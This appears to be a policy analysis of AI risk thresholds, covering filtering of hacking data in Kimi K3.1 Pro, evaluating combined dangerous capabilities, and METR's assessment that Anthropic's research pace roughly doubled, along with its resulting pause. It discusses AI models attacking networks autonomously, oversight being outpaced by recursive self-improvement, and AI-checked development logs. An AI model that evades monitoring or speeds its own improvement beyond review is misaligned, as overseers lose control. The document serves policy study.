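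| Model | Security material kept | Security material removed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | No published figure |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 81.0% |

With the security material, the score rose by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. Without it, the score rose by 47.7 points, so removing the material reduced the rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The most obvious explanation is that general improvement produced most of the rise and the hazardous material added a little.

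That reading depends partly on the scale, because a few points near the top of a test can represent a large difference. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.5 to 9.5 with the material and to 4.3 without it, so removal eliminated more than half of the increase.

The empty cell is a bigger problem, because to separate the two influences Moonshot would also have to train a version of K3 without security material. If that version scored 30%, the material would have helped K3 little and helped more as the model improved. If it scored 10%, the material would have helped a great deal from the start, and K3.1 Pro's 81% could partly reflect that benefit, because K3.1 Pro was built on the version of K3 that had seen the material.

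The remaining 47.7 points also don't measure general ability alone. Moonshot kept its ordinary coding tasks, and finding a memory error to repair it is similar to finding one to exploit it. Some of the gain could come from coding practice that wouldn't improve a model's performance in biology or business. The training included security tasks, so Maier is too generous in writing that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose.

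Moonshot's immediate goal was to avoid releasing an open model that was better at hacking than those already available, which did not require settling any of these questions. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. The released version of K3.1 Pro did not beat that score, but the version with security material would have.

Tests by AISI, the British institute, suggest that the removal achieved little in absolute terms. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which AISI published in December, reports that the released model was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. AISI had found in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, and K3.1 Pro fits that pattern despite the removal. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model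 on security material.

Filtering probably affects biology and hacking differently because hacking depends more on general skills. Much of the danger in biology lies in particular facts, which a filter can find. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove. But one experiment filtered the training data from the start and the other filtered it late in training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

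### When every part passes and the whole is dangerous

Supporters of a general label worry that separate tests can clear a model whose abilities are dangerous only in combination. For example, a project might require planning, use of technical software and specialist knowledge. An evaluator who raises the alarm when a model scores 80% on any of the three could clear a model that scores lower on each but can still complete the project.

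| Model | Planning | Software | Knowledge | Alarm? | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 75% | No | 42% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 95% | Yes | 9% |

If each score is the chance of completing that part of the project, the last column is the product of the three scores. The evaluator would restrict model B and clear model A, even though A is almost five times as likely to succeed. Lowering the threshold to 70% would restrict A too, but also many models with one strong skill and no dangerous combination of skills.

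In the July tests, Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any of the 41 browser flaws, but it completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once someone had directed it to and given it initial access. An evaluator who had relied on the browser test alone, which covers only one part of an attack, would probably have missed this.

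Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that evaluators should test the whole task, as the simulated network does. To complete the task, a model has to plan, use tools and apply its knowledge of security, and evaluators don't have to decide beforehand which ability matters most. This reply is strong for hacking, because a model can safely carry out the complete attack in a simulation.

It is weaker for biology, where researchers can test only harmless stand-ins or separate pieces of the work and have to guess how the pieces combine. An end-to-end test also covers only the system the evaluator assembled. If attackers connect a general model to a specialised biological one, evaluators learn little about the pair from testing either model alone.

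### How independent the monitoring can be

Regulators can track a model's hacking and biology capabilities without deciding whether it is AGI, but they still have to account for its general ability. Performance on end-to-end tasks in particular is likely to follow a score for general ability quite closely, because these tasks draw on many skills at once.

Regulators can use a general score to predict a model's test results as well as to decide when to test. If models at a certain index level usually complete a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, a new model at that level that completes it in eight has an unusual strength that the index alone would not reveal. Regulators should treat an unusually low result more cautiously, because the next version may not have the same weakness. K3 was weak at browser exploits, but within three months a successor solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks.

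Specialised biological models need a different trigger, since they have no score for general ability. A regulator could revive the lower compute threshold from Biden's executive order, or ask developers whether their training data include dangerous viruses.

Dangerous capabilities are easiest to track apart from general ability when they depend on knowledge that a developer can identify and remove. Hacking is harder to separate, and loss of control may be the hardest, because measuring that danger requires measuring general ability in some form. Evaluators can still report how long and how reliably a model works alone without deciding what to call that ability.

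## Whether faster AI research can be recognised in time

Automated AI R&D, the use of AI to do AI research and engineering, is a specific capability that could improve all the others. If a developer's models speed up its research, it may have new models that are better at hacking, virology and evading oversight before evaluators finish testing the current ones. Evaluators also can't measure the danger by testing one model, because it comes from the pace of the whole company's work, which depends on staff and chips as well as AI.

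Assessors can measure the pace of AI research without deciding whether any model is AGI. But they have to choose a measure of progress, an earlier period for comparison, and a way to work out how much of the change is due to AI.

### What counts as doubling the pace

Anthropic's threshold is met if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost, or AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

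"Twice as fast" means as much progress in one year as the company would previously have made in two. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a developer that doubled its pace would make an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain, twice the usual amount, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

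Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The company must "observe or expect" a doubling relative to both. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

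Whether progress has doubled can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose that, before AI contributed much, a company's score on a capability index rose by 10 points a year on average and by 12 points a year during its best three generations. A rise of 20 points a year would be double the average, but only 1.7 times the rate of the best stretch.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine tests of whether AI can replace researchers and how fast progress is happening, but they set the levels differently. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

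| Company | Replacing researchers | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI research scientist with superhuman ability | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |

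A company that doubled its pace of research because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what counts as "substantial". OpenAI's requirement that the faster pace last for several months guards against false alarms, but it also delays recognition. A company working at five times its old speed would make as much progress in a three-month wait as it used to make in 15 months.

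Anterola and colleagues also base their proposed minimum standard for this danger on the rate of progress. A shared minimum would help only if companies also used the same baseline and measure. Otherwise, each company could choose a comparison that kept it below the threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means achieving two years of gains in one, or 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply a 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

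Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for the labour needed at the start of a doubling. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work.

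This suggests that developers could get an early warning by tracking how much AI speeds up their researchers. They could treat a fourfold gain in effective labour as a sign that a doubling of progress might be near. But this gain is hard to measure. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. That increase doesn't necessarily mean that engineers were making useful discoveries eight times as fast.

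Asking researchers is no more reliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but the agreement may be a coincidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the staff answered with emoji and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

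### Anthropic's staff survey

METR had criticised an earlier staff survey. In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model, as well as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes were not public.

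In its May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey than in a large one.

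More seriously, Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. A company might double its pace of research while people still chose every research question, and a test of whether AI could replace those people would not detect the speedup.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because newer evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the results of faster research appear in finished models.

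### "Less than a factor of 2"

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the leading indicators in Anthropic's August Risk Report pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI drove the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

In the private version of the August report, the central estimate was just below two, closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version. The public wording, "less than a factor of 2", is accurate for 1.97 but would be equally accurate for 1.2, so readers could not tell how near the company was to its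 own threshold. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

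The August report also described "Model 2", an unreleased model stronger than any Anthropic had on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Acceleration is especially hard to recognise in this situation, since a developer whose tests can't distinguish its two latest models can't tell how quickly its models are improving.

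### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR also published a much broader investigation on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

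Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
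| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only possible errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce the wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it is.

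METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration and make the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Its scores would then be a poor guide to its progress, and the 1.9 may be right.

The answer also depends on what Anthropic has to prove. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, it could not show with 95% confidence either that its pace had doubled or that it had not. The policy doesn't specify a level of confidence. Because reaching the threshold mainly calls for more security and monitoring, Anthropic should have to show that its pace has not doubled.

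METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of that rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. That would still satisfy the policy's condition on causes, which requires only that automation be a substantial part of the explanation. But Anthropic's staff, who were closest to the work, had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

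Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That is a reasonable reading of "about twice", but the evidence is also compatible with a pace well short of double. The evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, and deciding which research idea to pursue rarely has a clear answer.

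### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced its own assessment in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compares three versions of them. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

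The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, appears to give the opposite answer. Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

Both statements can be true because the system card is about one existing model, while the filing is about the company's pace, including progress it has not yet made. Suppose Anthropic had measured a pace 1.9 times the old one and expected its next two models to raise it to 2.3 times. It could correctly find that no current model had met the threshold but that the company had, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects.

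Counting expectations is sensible, since requiring proof would trigger the threshold too late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and in the filing Anthropic does not specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the verdict in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that crosses a safety threshold should tell the public directly, not just disclose it in a share prospectus.

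The verdict also exposes a gap in the policy, which requires full outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports when a model has crossed this threshold. It is unclear whether the requirement applies if the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has. Anthropic could close the gap by applying the requirement to its next report in either case.

### Why the evidence comes late

According to the November filing, much of Anthropic's evidence comes from "lagging indicators", which change only after the research has sped up. Suppose a company's index score normally rises by one point a month, and the pace doubles on 1 January. If any model's score could be wrong by three points, the new trend would take about three months to stand out from the old one. If training and testing added three more months, the company would recognise the change in July, after making as much progress in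 six months as it used to make in a year.

Leading indicators can shorten this delay. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. A company could count such experiments every week. But more experiments don't always produce more discoveries, so early signals are less certain than later ones. Developers could use leading indicators to decide when to investigate and add monitoring, then use index scores to check whether the signals were right.

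Outsiders learn of an acceleration even later, because they see only the models a company releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old one and made a lasting change look more likely. METR therefore dated each model from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

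Anthropic's policy gives outsiders some view of its internal models. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering any internal model that it has found to pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than earlier ones. It must also publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of that finding, however long staff have already been using the model. If research moved twice as fast, a six-month gap between reports would contain as much progress as a year did before.

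Even METR's view was incomplete. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions included forecasts for future models, which are central to a threshold that Anthropic met on the basis of expectations.

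Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Publishing methods for faster research could indeed worsen the problem the threshold is meant to address. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

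METR could at least disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, so its report deserves more weight than Anthropic's word alone. A government could go further by reading the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena that evidence, which would let officials check the forecasts without revealing them to competitors.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This evidence comes from one company, so it can't establish how fast the whole industry is moving.

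In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts could be reconciled. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stayed the same, if improvements were also becoming harder to find. Progress could also have sped up between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely for any help that AI gives researchers. Each account comes from the company it describes. An investigation like METR's at Google DeepMind would help show whether the two companies are progressing at different speeds or only measuring their progress differently.

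### Anthropic's pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave as his first concern that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. On 30 November he announced what his own company had done. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports four measures:

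- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models.
- It pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
- It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It will wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to improve later ones.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, which gave staff time to work on security and alignment. During that time, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He did not present the measures as a required response to the threshold, and the policy doesn't require a pause when the threshold is reached. The plans in the policy are for ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development that other AI systems check for threats, and more thorough alignment tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic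 hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates.

A stronger commitment in the policy probably doesn't apply. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic would struggle to find such evidence.

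The pause in releases does little by itself to slow automated research, because the models that speed up Anthropic's work are the ones its own staff use. It also leaves the public with fewer new models from which to judge the company's progress. The delays to training and internal deployment address the danger more directly.

The 14-day wait does too, but it is short. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research for about a sixth of the time, and a 60-day wait for two-thirds of it. Researchers could still use the previous model, so either wait would slow progress by less than those fractions suggest. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

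*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A waiting period between the end of a model's training and its use by researchers would be easier to check than a threshold on the pace of progress, because an inspector could find both dates in the company's records. Nobody would have to decide whether progress was 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast as before, or how much of it was due to AI. The inspector would still need a rule for which models advance the frontier and which uses count as improving the next model, since a company could otherwise describe its capability research as safety testing.
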